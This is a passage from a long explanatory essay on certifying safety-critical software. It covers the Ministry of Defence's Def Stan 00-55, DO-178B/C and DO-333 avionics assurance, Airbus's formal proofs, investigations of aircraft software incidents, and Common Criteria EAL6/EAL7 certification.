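The Ministry of Defence revised the standard in August 1997. The new issue, *Def Stan 00-55* (1997), covered "safety related" rather than only "safety critical" software, and had a section on software of different integrity levels. Escher Technologies, which sells verification tools, says that the standard still called for formal specification and design, alongside static analysis and testing. The accompanying guidance, *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT2)/2(1997)* (1997), used SHOLIS as an example.

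Few suppliers followed that example. Andy German led a group at QinetiQ, a defence research company, that gave the ministry independent advice on certifying aircraft. He wrote in *CrossTalk* (2003) that formal methods were not widely adopted. Some aircraft then entering service had been in development since the late 1970s, before the standard existed and when the tools were poor. For newer aircraft, the ministry wanted quick delivery and bought many components off the shelf. The makers of these components followed civil aviation rules, which did not require formal methods. Unlike RATP, which had commissioned new software for METEOR, the ministry was often buying software that already existed.

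In December 2004 the ministry issued a new version of 00-56, and on 29 April 2005 it declared 00-55 obsolete. The new approach was goal-based, meaning that a supplier had to argue that its system was safe and support the argument with evidence, but could choose its own methods. The ministry had been using such arguments for aircraft since 1992. German gives two reasons for using them. They don't restrict designers with overly prescriptive requirements, and they can cope with rapidly changing technology. Neither reason implies that proof had failed where people used it.

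The change left a gap in guidance on developing software. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), people expected 00-56 to provide that guidance, but several attempts to write it had little success. Escher says that suppliers turned to civil standards or went on using the old 00-55, which remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The ministry needed clarity and consistency when buying software, so it decided to re-issue the standard.

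### What the ministry found in avionics code

The ministry could still have an aircraft's code examined when it bought one whose software it could no longer influence. One such aircraft was Lockheed's C-130J Hercules, a military transport. Granville and Harrison (1998) report that the ministry commissioned an outside assessment of the C-130J because it had so many safety-critical software systems.

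The assessors used *static analysis*, examining a program without running it. One kind looks for variables that the program reads before they are set. Another derives a formula for each path through a procedure, giving the outputs in terms of the inputs, and an analyst then compares the formula with the specification. Full proof against a formal specification was also possible but, according to German, proceeded at about five lines per person per day. This is within the range Young and McHugh estimated in 1987.

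German pools results from flight control, engine control, anti-icing and other systems, ranging from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code. He says the retrospective work cost less than $13 million per aircraft on average, under 0.4% of development costs. The next table gives some of the anomaly rates he reports.

| Code | Anomalies per thousand lines |
|---|---|
| C, worst | 500 |
| C, average range | 26 to 167 |
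| C, best (generated automatically) | 12.5 |
| Ada, average | 25 |
| Ada, best (generated automatically) | 4.8 |
| SPARK, average | 4 |

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. If that share held for average Ada code, the code would have had one such anomaly per 4,000 lines.

German also compared code developed to Level A and Level B of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. Level A requires more demanding tests than Level B, but he found no discernible difference in anomaly rates between the two. He concluded that even the most extensive testing doesn't remove the anomalies that static analysis finds.

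Dewi Daniels, who led one of the analysis teams at Lloyd's Register, disputes this in the mailing-list discussion *Thorough Test Suite?* (Daniels 2019). He says that German's figures come from the C-130J work of the mid-1990s, and that most of the code had not yet gone through DO-178B verification when his colleagues analysed it. The anomalies fell into about seven categories, ranging from defects that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents. Daniels was recalling work from more than 20 years earlier, but he had done some of it himself, and German's article doesn't say what stage of testing each program had reached.

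Daniels personally analysed the worst program in German's table, which had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had used a single contractor to write the program. The design didn't match the requirements, and the code didn't match the design. Certification worked in this case, because an engineer responsible for it rejected the software and Lockheed bought a replacement from another firm.

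If Daniels is right, the comparison can't show whether Level A testing works, because the suppliers hadn't finished that testing. It may still show that they wrote Level A code no more carefully than Level B code. That would be unsurprising, since the levels differ mainly in how thoroughly people check the software, and extra checks improve a program only if they find faults and somebody fixes them.

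SPARK affects the program earlier, while people are writing it. The SPARK figure comes from only one program, the C-130J's mission computer. Lockheed developed it with help from Praxis, and Daniels (2014), in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, believes they proved the code against its specification. The best automatically generated Ada did almost as well, so the low rate may come as much from restrictions on how people could write the code as from proof.

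A fair test of Level A would compare the number of safety-related faults that remain after verification in Level A and Level B programs from the same supplier. German's totals can't substitute for this comparison because 99% of the anomalies were harmless. Level A code could have had far fewer dangerous faults and still have shown almost the same overall anomaly rate.

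## How Level A avionics software is assured, 1992 to 2026

Level A and Level B, the two grades German compared, come from DO-178B. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, issued this guidance on aircraft software in 1992 and replaced it with DO-178C in late 2011. Both versions require developers to write down what the software should do, test that it does it, and keep records an inspector can follow, rather than provide proofs.

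Engineers first work out what would happen if a system on the aircraft failed, then put the worst outcome into one of five categories. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes these as running from "catastrophic", which can mean several deaths and the loss of the aircraft, down to no effect on safety. The category determines the software level, which determines the objectives the developer must meet. The table's counts for DO-178C come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools.

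| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Level A has two more objectives than Level B, but 12 more of its objectives require an independent check, meaning one by somebody who did not produce the item. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* counts 43 of Level A's 71 objectives as verification.

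Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew if it is flying low with the landing gear up. The developers turn this into high-level requirements for the software and then into low-level requirements for each function. Programmers write the source code, and a compiler translates it into the object code that the processor runs. At each step, someone checks the result against the step before. Every requirement must lead to code and tests, and all the code must trace back to a requirement.

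### Testing "A or (B and C)"

Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the program those tests exercised. For Level A, they use the strictest measure, *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). For each yes-or-no condition in a decision, the tests must show that changing it alone can change the outcome. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives five steps for checking a developer's claim of coverage without a special tool.

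The gear warning should sound if A or (B and C), where A means that the crew is pressing the button, B that the aircraft is low and C that the gear is up. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Button pressed (A) | Aircraft low (B) | Gear up (C) | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Sounds |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Silent |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Silent |
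| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in B, tests 1 and 3 only in C, and tests 2 and 4 only in A. The outcome differs within each pair. A decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations but needs a minimum of n + 1 tests for MC/DC, according to the toolmaker LDRA. With six conditions, the minimum is 7 tests instead of 64.

At Level B, the tests only have to make the decision true at least once and false at least once, and tests 1 and 2 do that. If the programmer had written "A or B" by mistake, both tests would still pass. Test 3 would catch the mistake, because the warning would sound with the gear down.

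But tests that achieve full MC/DC coverage can also miss errors. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A or B) and C". The test button now does nothing while the gear is down. The four tests achieve full coverage of this program too, and it passes all four. A different fourth test, with the button pressed, the aircraft low and the gear down, would also satisfy the criterion and would expose the error, so whether the tester finds it depends on which acceptable test they choose.

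### What DO-333 accepts in place of tests

Before DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, anyone who wanted to replace some of these tests with proofs had to persuade the authorities to accept an alternative method.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) explains the new rules. A developer may use proof for a few objectives or as the main evidence for many. Proof can support reviews of the requirements, design and code, and it can replace tests that the program meets its requirements and copes with abnormal inputs. For the gear warning, the developer could write a postcondition stating that the warning is on exactly when A or (B and C) is true. The proof has to cover all eight combinations of A, B and C, so it would fail if the code had the misplaced brackets.

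The method must be *sound*, meaning the tool never accepts a false property as true, though it may raise false alarms. In *abstract interpretation*, for example, a tool calculates a range that is certain to contain every value a variable can take. If the range for a divisor is 1 to 50, the program can't divide by zero there. If the range is −1 to 50, the tool must raise an alarm, even if the divisor never reaches zero.

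The developer must also justify every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send. If the proof is about the source code, the developer must show that the property still holds in the compiled code.

MC/DC doesn't apply to a proof, because nobody runs any tests. DO-333 replaces it with four other activities:

- The developer confirms that each requirement has been fully verified and that the assumptions are justified.
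- The requirements must specify an output for every input. A rule for when the warning sounds is incomplete if nothing specifies when it stays silent.
- The outputs may depend only on the inputs named in the design. A gear warning that also depended on airspeed would fail this check.
- Someone looks for code that serves no requirement, including code that can never run.

The last of these must use a review or an analysis "other than formal". Moy and Ledinot explain that any practical formal tool would miss some of this code, and DO-178C doesn't allow tools that miss things. They also concede that formal methods can't find every missing requirement.

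Formal verification tools also need checking. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, explains that under DO-178B the developer ran the tool on representative cases and confirmed that it gave the expected results. Trust in a prover therefore rested partly on tests, and this check was much lighter than RATP's. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that few formal tools had been qualified, so between 2014 and 2016 the agency paid Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker, to study whether qualifying them was feasible.

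Souyris and colleagues expect that DO-178 will always require tests on the real hardware, because someone has to check that the program and the computer work together. New aircraft often have new flight control computers, and running the software on them helps engineers find hardware defects. If a manufacturer replaced too many tests with proofs, it might find those defects later.

### How Airbus replaced unit tests with proofs

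Airbus started moving formal tools from its research projects to its software teams in 2001. According to an Airbus presentation (2004), the company wanted tools that ordinary avionics developers could use and that would bring benefits early. In 2002 it began using Caveat, a proof tool for programs written in C, to replace unit tests.

For each function, an engineer writes the low-level requirements as preconditions and postconditions during detailed design. A programmer then writes the function, and Caveat tries to prove that the code meets those conditions. Airbus has used this "unit proof" for parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. Moy and Ledinot report, without giving a figure, that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra checks on the compiled code, mainly because engineers can repeat the proofs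 automatically when the software changes.

Unit proof covers one function at a time, with simple stand-ins for the other functions it calls. If one function returns a height in metres and another calls it expecting feet, both could meet their own requirements and both proofs could succeed. Airbus still relies on integration tests to find such errors.

Other tools fill some of the gaps. Astrée uses abstract interpretation to show that a program has no run-time errors, such as division by zero. Souyris and colleagues report that it gave almost no false alarms on programs of 500,000 lines, but only after its developers had specialised it for a particular family of control programs. Fluctuat calculates limits on rounding errors, a weak point of the SHOLIS proofs. Another tool, aiT, calculates an upper limit on how long each task can take.

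*Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, describes how Airbus combined these tools in a new development process. Verification accounted for about 70% of the cost of its avionics software, and the company wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. It had not reached that target by 2018. Brahmi and colleagues were confident of a 50% gain on the first two projects but did not yet have definite measurements.

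*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) reports results from three new products, on which about 60 developers worked. Engineers proved 98.5% of the 3,315 C functions and tested the others. About 10% of the functions needed someone to write a *loop invariant*, a condition that stays true each time the program repeats a loop, and only 2.3% needed a person to guide part of the proof. The proof tool couldn't handle another 230 routines written in assembly language, so proof covered about 92% of all routines. Airbus has made the process compulsory for new avionics software that it develops itself.

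Airbus gives each developer 12 days of training in code proof, plus continuing help from specialists. Better tools and the choice of small, simple functions made this possible. The training addresses one of the old objections to code proof, the shortage of people who could do it.

The figures are much less useful for judging safety. They are counts of proofs, and Airbus has not published how many faults the proofs exposed or compared the finished programs with ones checked by testing instead. The company also admits that developers sometimes wrote the code before the requirements, which carries the same risk as SACEM's postconditions.

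### A verified compiler

Manufacturers have usually checked the compiler's output to show that a property proved for the source code still holds after compilation, because qualifying the compiler itself takes too much work.

CompCert is a C compiler with a mathematical proof that the code it produces behaves as the source code specifies. At the start of 2026 it was officially qualified for a new computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional turboprops. In an announcement in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), AbsInt, the firm that sells CompCert, describes this as the first time anyone could claim certification credit for critical avionics software by using a compiler. A developer who has proved the source code can now drop some of the tests on the object code.

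This closes most of the gap that the METEOR proofs left between the last B text and the running program. But the CompCert project called the qualification "a huge effort", and it came about eight years after Airbus reported that it was moving the compiler into operational projects.

### Dassault, NASA and the missing count

Dassault began experimenting with proof in 2004 on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. It wanted to show that abnormal inputs could not violate the program's assumptions, most of which were limits on the range of a value. Abstract interpretation proved that about 85% of these assumptions held, and provers working from preconditions and postconditions dealt with the rest.

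Setting up the analysis took about one person-month, similar to the time control engineers had been spending to check the same properties by hand for every release. The first analysis therefore saved no time, but each later one saved about a person-month. Dassault had never tested these properties, so it could not say whether proof took less effort than testing.

In 2014, NASA published three case studies by Cofer and Miller of Rockwell Collins. Cofer and Miller analyzed the same flight guidance system using theorem proving, abstract interpretation and *model checking*, in which a computer searches a system's possible states for one that breaks a rule. They wanted to show developers what evidence each method could provide for DO-178C. The studies were not a complete certification effort, so no authority had to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

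Nobody appears to publish a count of how often manufacturers have claimed credit under DO-333. Wiels explains in *Formal Methods in Aerospace* that applicants negotiate with the authorities over each aircraft throughout its development. Applicants have little reason to publish the details. Rockwell Collins's *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* says that companies have less need than researchers to publicise formal methods work. AbsInt describes Airbus's uses of CompCert only as "currently undisclosed projects".

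The best-known example, unit proof on the A380, began under DO-178B, before the supplement existed. Airbus and Dassault employees helped write the supplement, and much of the published evidence for it comes from the same small group. They know the subject well, but they were unlikely to report that their own guidance was unhelpful. Proof could be rare in avionics outside Airbus, or fairly common but confidential.

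### What Level A costs

Many developers think Level A is too expensive. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) describes an industry survey in which many respondents thought MC/DC was difficult and its cost "exorbitant". This is opinion, and there seems to be no public study that compares the cost of the same software at Level A and at a lower level. Any cost multiplier a toolmaker quotes for Level A is therefore best treated as an estimate.

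The available figures compare verification with other work. Moy and Ledinot cite a NASA research document for the claim that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. Airbus's 70% share for verification is 2.3 times as much as the rest. Neither figure isolates the cost of Level A, because software at Levels B and C also needs a great deal of testing.

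The rules give some idea of where Level A's extra cost comes from. A decision with one condition needs two tests at both Level A and Level B. The gear warning needs four tests at Level A and two at Level B, and a decision with six conditions needs at least seven at Level A. The cost of MC/DC therefore depends on how often a program combines several conditions in one decision. Independent checks on 12 more objectives may well cost more than the tests, but nobody has published the hours, and the evidence available for Level A is much weaker than LOCK's time sheets.

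### Why the regime has lasted

Avionics certification has lasted mainly because a manufacturer can't sell an airliner without it. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, EASA accepts DO-178C as a way of meeting Europe's rules and expects applicants to satisfy every objective for the software's level. Manufacturers may propose another method, but they still have to convince the authority. By contrast, government offices that found class A1 too expensive could buy ordinary computers, and most did.

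The market makes this easier to enforce. Only a few companies build large airliners, and they sell the same basic design for decades. Their competitors have to meet the same requirements, so a careful manufacturer doesn't lose customers to a newcomer that skips the tests. Gligor and colleagues described that problem in mass-market software. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators also want to avoid crashes.

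The industry also has a large influence on the rules. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) lists people from Airbus, Rockwell Collins, Eurocopter and Praxis, as well as NASA and Canada's defence research agency, among the members of the group that drafted DO-333. The wider committee aimed not to make DO-178C harder to satisfy than DO-178B. Suppliers did not succeed in shaping Britain's 00-55 in the same way.

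For more than 30 years, regulators have required the avionics industry to produce expensive evidence, but not proofs. Airbus turned to proof because compulsory verification was taking up most of its software budget and proof looked cheaper than some of the tests. The rules therefore created demand for proof, but only for the parts of a program where its cost was competitive with that of testing.

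## Failures of flight-critical software in service

Accident statistics rarely separate software from other equipment, so they don't directly show how well certified software performs. In the categories that Boeing and many safety agencies use, a software fault counts as a system or component failure, as does a jammed valve or a broken wire. Anyone who wants to know how often software caused an accident has to read the investigation reports.

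Specialists in aviation software commonly claim that no airline passenger has died because a program failed to meet its requirements. Nobody seems to publish a count that would settle this, but the six cases below are consistent with the claim. In the fatal cases, the software appears to have done what its designers specified.

| Case | Where the fault lay | Harm | Would proof of the code against its requirements have caught it? |
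|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 power loss (2015 directive) | Code against requirement | None; Boeing found it in a laboratory | Probably |
| Boeing 777 near Perth (2005) | Code against requirement, or a gap in the requirement | Near-stall, safe landing | Only if the requirement covered restarts |
| Qantas flight 72, Airbus A330 (2008) | Requirement itself | At least 119 injured, 12 seriously | No |
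| Boeing 737 MAX (2018 and 2019) | Hazard classification | 346 dead | No |
| Airbus A400M at Seville (2015) | Configuration data | 4 dead | No |
| JetBlue Airbus A320 (2025) | Probably hardware or radiation, perhaps with a weakness in the software design | 22 minor injuries | Probably not |

### Two faults that a code proof might have caught

In 2015 Boeing discovered that a 787 could lose all its alternating current after 248 days of continuous power. A software counter in each generator's control unit overflowed after that time and put the unit into a failsafe mode. According to a directive from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the Federal Register (2015), if an airline had switched on the four main units at the same time, all four would shut down together in any phase of flight, and the crew could lose control of the aircraft. Having four units gave no protection because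 they all ran the same software. The directive gives no software level, but a failure with that consequence would normally require Level A.

The FAA didn't describe the counter, but 248 days is how long a signed 32-bit number lasts if it counts hundredths of a second:

2³¹ ÷ 100 ≈ 21.5 million seconds ≈ 248.6 days

If that is what happened, the mistake is a larger version of the signed-byte error in the file server. A code proof that covered overflow, as the SHOLIS proofs did, would have required showing that the counter never passes its maximum, which nobody could prove for a unit that may run indefinitely.

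An engineer could still have completed the proof by assuming that airlines switch their aircraft off more often than once every 248 days. The FAA sought to make that assumption true by ordering airlines to power down each 787 at least every 120 days, at an estimated $85 each time. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this order with a requirement to install new software.

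The Boeing 777 fault occurred in flight on 1 August 2005, as a 777 bound for Kuala Lumpur was climbing out of Perth. The aircraft's nose pitched up, and it rose to about 41,000 feet while its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The stall warning went off. The crew disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traced the upset to the unit that measures the aircraft's motion, which contained six accelerometers. Accelerometer 5 had failed in June 2001 and begun to give falsely high values. The unit stopped using it and recorded the failure in a maintenance memory. But the software restarted every time the aircraft's power went off and on, and it didn't check that memory when it restarted. When accelerometer 6 failed four years later, the software excluded it and started using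 accelerometer 5 again.

The error had been in the software from the beginning. Other functions suppressed it in version 3 until the manufacturer changed those functions in 1998 to make repairs easier. The developers had followed DO-178A, the 1985 predecessor of DO-178B, and tested the program against its requirements, but none of their tests combined a high false reading, a restart and a second large failure.

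This makes the fault hard to classify. The designers intended the unit to use only working sensors, but the program didn't do that. If they had written down that a failed sensor must stay excluded after a restart, a code proof would have failed and exposed the error. If the written requirements didn't cover restarts, the proof could have succeeded despite the error.

Boeing had put a function in the flight computer to moderate false accelerations of this kind. Boeing's later analysis and tests indicated that such values could not occur, but it kept the function. The ATSB concluded that this function, together with a backup unit, prevented a more severe upset. The FAA ordered airlines to go back to version 3 within the month, and the manufacturer later released version 8, which removed the error.

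### Qantas flight 72 and the 1.2-second gap

The flight control software on Qantas flight 72 was Level 1, the strictest level in DO-178A. On 7 October 2008 the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its computers pushed the nose down, throwing almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. The computers pushed the nose down again, less violently, almost three minutes later.

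The computers used the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls if this angle is too large, so the computers lower the nose to prevent a stall. The ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011) explains that three units supplied the angle, and the computers normally averaged the values from units 1 and 2. If either of these values strayed from those of the other two units, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. They then had to take a new reading, because Airbus considered a value older than that unusable in a sharp manoeuvre.

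Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and unit 1 briefly reports 50. The computers ignore the 50 and use the remembered value for 1.2 seconds. If unit 1 is reporting 2 degrees again when that period ends, the flight continues normally. But if it produces a second spike at that moment, the computers can accept the false value and respond to a stall that isn't happening. On flight 72, unit 1 produced repeated spikes, and some had this spacing.

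Airbus had written the functional requirements in a formal graphical notation, which let it generate much of the code automatically. Simulations after the accident showed that the dive commands were consistent with the system's intended logic. A proof that the code met its requirements would therefore almost certainly have succeeded without preventing the dive.

A design proof might have done better. Airbus required the aircraft to behave acceptably if one of the three values ran away. If someone had formalized this as the property that no sequence of readings from one unit can cause a dive, a model checker run on the algorithm would probably have found the two spikes, provided that the engineers let the faulty unit report any sequence of values. They might well have restricted its readings instead. Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but in its experience a flight had very few of them, and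 the unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes among the ways it could fail. A model based on that experience would have excluded the readings that caused the accident.

Airbus's safety assessment of the flight control system, which ran to more than 2,000 pages, had the same weakness. The assessors recognized that a false angle could cause a dive that the crew could not counteract, and they classed this as "hazardous". They found one way for it to happen, two units giving wrong values at once, and calculated that this would occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which met Airbus's own target.

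The A330 and A340 flew more than 28 million hours with one such event. At a true rate of one per billion hours, the chance of seeing at least one would have been about 3%. The calculation may have been right for the combination it covered, but it did not include the way this fault led to the event.

The ATSB points out that one event in 28 million hours is within the certification limit for a hazardous failure, which is one in ten million hours. But because this estimate rests on a single event, the true rate could have been as high as one in six million by the 95% standard behind the zero-failure rule.

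Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing another one. It had first used an algorithm from its A320, but on a test flight in December 1991 this algorithm rejected a correct value because both units on the other side of the aircraft were temporarily wrong. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second memory. Europe's regulator, EASA, told the investigators that an authority would not normally look closely at such a change. After the accident, Airbus redesigned the algorithm again.

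### How Boeing classified the 737 MAX hazard

Engineers assign each failure a category that determines how rare it must be, so a wrong category can weaken all the later work. A "major" failure may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one at most once in a billion.

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because of how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. When the angle got too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. False high readings from a single sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. On both flights MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the crews lost control.

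The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the tail movement. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but did not simulate the false sensor reading, which also set off several other warnings on the accident flights. During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

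Nothing in this account suggests that the MCAS software violated its requirements. The requirements allowed MCAS to act on data from a single sensor and to act again after a pilot had corrected the trim, and it did both. A formal proof of the code would have confirmed that it met those requirements. If the hazard classification alone had determined the software level, MCAS would have needed only Level C.

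A design proof would have covered this failure only if someone had specified that MCAS must never respond to a false reading from one sensor by pushing the nose down harder than the pilots can correct. Boeing's engineers had no strong reason to impose that condition on a failure they considered only "major". They mostly misjudged how pilots would behave in a cockpit full of alarms, and no proof about the software could have corrected that. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once for each high reading.

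### Missing data at Seville and corrupted data on the A320

An Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville on 9 May 2015, on its first flight, killing four of the six people aboard. Three of its four engines had stopped responding properly to the pilots. Reuters reported that workers installing software had accidentally erased data that the engines' computers needed to interpret readings from their torque sensors. An Airbus executive blamed poor quality control in final assembly, and the company told operators to check the engine computers on every A400M before its next flight.

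Engine control software is normally at Level A. A proof of the A400M's engine control software would have assumed that the engines' data were present, so someone would have had to check the data separately, as RATP did on METEOR. The designers could also have required that the engines not start without their data, and a proof could then have covered that requirement.

Investigators have not settled the cause of the A320 incident. A JetBlue A320 was cruising in smooth air on 30 October 2025 when it pitched down and lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive. In *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, France's accident investigation bureau describes a dive of four to five seconds and says it probably began as the aircraft switched between two of its elevator and aileron computers (ELACs).

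On 28 November 2025, Airbus warned airlines in its *Alert Operators Transmission* that one type of ELAC, a flight-control computer, was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, an unwanted elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. EASA (2025) told airlines to replace L104 with L103+. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, according to *Single Event Upset* by SIDC, a Belgian space weather centre. SIDC thinks the most likely trigger was a high-energy particle that flipped a bit in the computer.

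The NTSB's preliminary report, which AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* dates to 29 January 2026, mentions the design of the ELAC software only as a possible contributing factor that Airbus identified. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their lawyers cast doubt on the radiation theory because the French notice points to a switchover instead. Both could be true, since corrupted data in one ELAC might have made the aircraft switch to another. EASA (2026) has since kept the ban on the affected computers but allowed airlines to fit other types as well as L103+.

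If a particle did flip a bit, a code proof would not have prevented the dive. The coded processor on Paris's line 14 was meant to catch this kind of error. Still, the remedy was to replace L104 with L103+ on the same type of computer, so L103+ presumably copes better with corrupted data. Engineers could look for such a weakness by trying to prove that no single flipped bit can cause a large elevator movement.

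### The faults that certification removed

A code proof would probably have caught the 787 counter overflow and might have caught the 777 fault, but neither killed anyone. This could suggest that coding errors hardly matter in aviation and that engineers should focus elsewhere.

These six faults, however, are the ones that went undetected before service. Level A testing is largely meant to find code that departs from its requirements, so such errors would be rare in accident reports even if programmers made them often, as long as the tests caught them.

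German's figures for military aircraft give some idea of how many dangerous errors there might be. At the rates he reports for average Ada code, a program of 100,000 lines would have about 25 safety-related anomalies. Certification probably removes a great many such errors if Daniels is right that most of this code was still awaiting verification, and if airliner software starts out in a similar state. Some errors may remain but never be triggered.

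Certification also catches bad requirements. The 1991 test flight exposed a fault in the A340's original algorithm that reviews and simulations had missed. The fault is publicly known only because its correction led to an accident 17 years later. Manufacturers have little reason to publicise faults they fix without incident.

Backups hide other faults from investigators. The 777 flew for four years with a failed accelerometer because its measuring unit was designed to keep working without it. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a NASA paper on the Perth upset, is named after this problem. A programming error that a backup computer masks may never lead to an official report.

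For these reasons, the six cases are poor evidence about the value of checking code, but they do suggest that regulators would gain little by requiring code proofs on top of Level A testing. Regulators might gain more by requiring proofs that a design stays safe whatever one faulty sensor reports. Such proofs could have caught the Qantas fault and, with the right hazard classification, the MCAS one. Airbus uses code proofs in place of some tests, so the proofs need to catch at least as many coding errors as the tests they replaced. Accident reports can't show whether they do, because almost none of those errors would have reached service either way.

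## Common Criteria evaluations at EAL6 and EAL7, 1999 to 2026

The Common Criteria, an international standard since 1999, requires some formal work at its highest levels, as the Orange Book did, whereas aviation regulators let developers decide whether to use formal proof. Far more products have reached EAL6 than ever reached the Orange Book's class A1, but EAL7 is about as rare as A1 was.

An evaluation starts from the developer's security target, which lists the product's security claims and specifies which part of the product the laboratory will examine. The file server's developer could include the label-checking program and exclude the login program. Even an EAL7 certificate for that target would give a buyer no evidence about whether the server can recognise the clerk.

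The laboratory checks the developer's documents against the requirements for the chosen level, tests the product and tries to break it. It then reports to a national authority, which decides whether to issue a certificate. In one case, Thales developed smart card software and commissioned the evaluation. The laboratory, CEA-Leti, finished its report on 11 December 2025, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, signed the certificate on 16 February 2026 (ANSSI, 2026). Buyers can look up the boundary of what was evaluated, because every certificate must come with the security target, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*.

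### What EAL6 and EAL7 add

The table puts into words the main requirements that ANSSI (2020) lists by number for each level.

| Requirement | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy model | None | None | Formal | Formal |
| Functional specification | Complete, in prose | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Semi-formal, plus a formal one |
| Design | Modules, in prose | Semi-formal | Complete, semi-formal | Same, plus a formal high-level design |
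| Mapping from design to code | Sample | Sample | Complete | Complete |
| Internal structure | No requirement | Well structured | As simple as possible | As simple as possible |
| Developer's tests | Against the basic design | Against the modules | Against the modules | Down to the code |
| Laboratory repeats developer's tests | Sample | Sample | Sample | All |
| Attacker to resist | Fairly weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong |

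At EAL4, the file server's developer could describe the open and relabel operations in ordinary prose. At EAL6, the developer would also have to formally model the clearance rule and prove that the modelled operations preserve it. Attempting that proof would expose the flaw in relabel. At EAL7, the developer would also have to prove that the formal specification and the formal high-level design agree.

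Evaluators score each attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment it takes. At EAL6 and EAL7, the product has to resist all but the most demanding attacks. But a developer can add this requirement, called AVA_VAN.5, to a lower level, and a plus sign after the level can indicate this addition. Spain's electronic passport, for example, is certified at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5. The formal work and the complete mapping to code therefore distinguish the top levels more clearly than attack resistance does.

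The same assurance level can also involve different amounts of scrutiny. ANSSI notes that laboratories score attacks on smart cards on a more demanding scale than attacks on other products. For requirements that the shared evaluation manual doesn't cover, French laboratories use their own methods, with ANSSI's approval. Germany's security agency, BSI, wrote guidelines for evaluating formal policy models, and Nguyen, of the card maker Gemalto, reports that his team took them into account in an early French evaluation. EAL7 certificates from two countries may therefore be based on somewhat different checks.

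### How many products hold each level

The Common Criteria portal's *Certified Products List* had 1,786 active certificates in mid-2025. The next table shows where those at EAL4 and above and those with no EAL came from.

| Level, with or without a plus | France | Germany | Netherlands | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL4 | 96 | 85 | 113 | 79 | 373 |
| EAL5 | 221 | 22 | 90 | 20 | 353 |
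| EAL6 | 70 | 59 | 41 | 1 | 171 |
| EAL7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| No EAL | 0 | 1 | 0 | 454 | 455 |

EAL6 accounted for almost 10% of active certificates and EAL7 for about 0.3%. The portal also listed 4,417 archived certificates but did not break them down by level, so its totals can't show how many products have ever been certified at EAL6 or EAL7.

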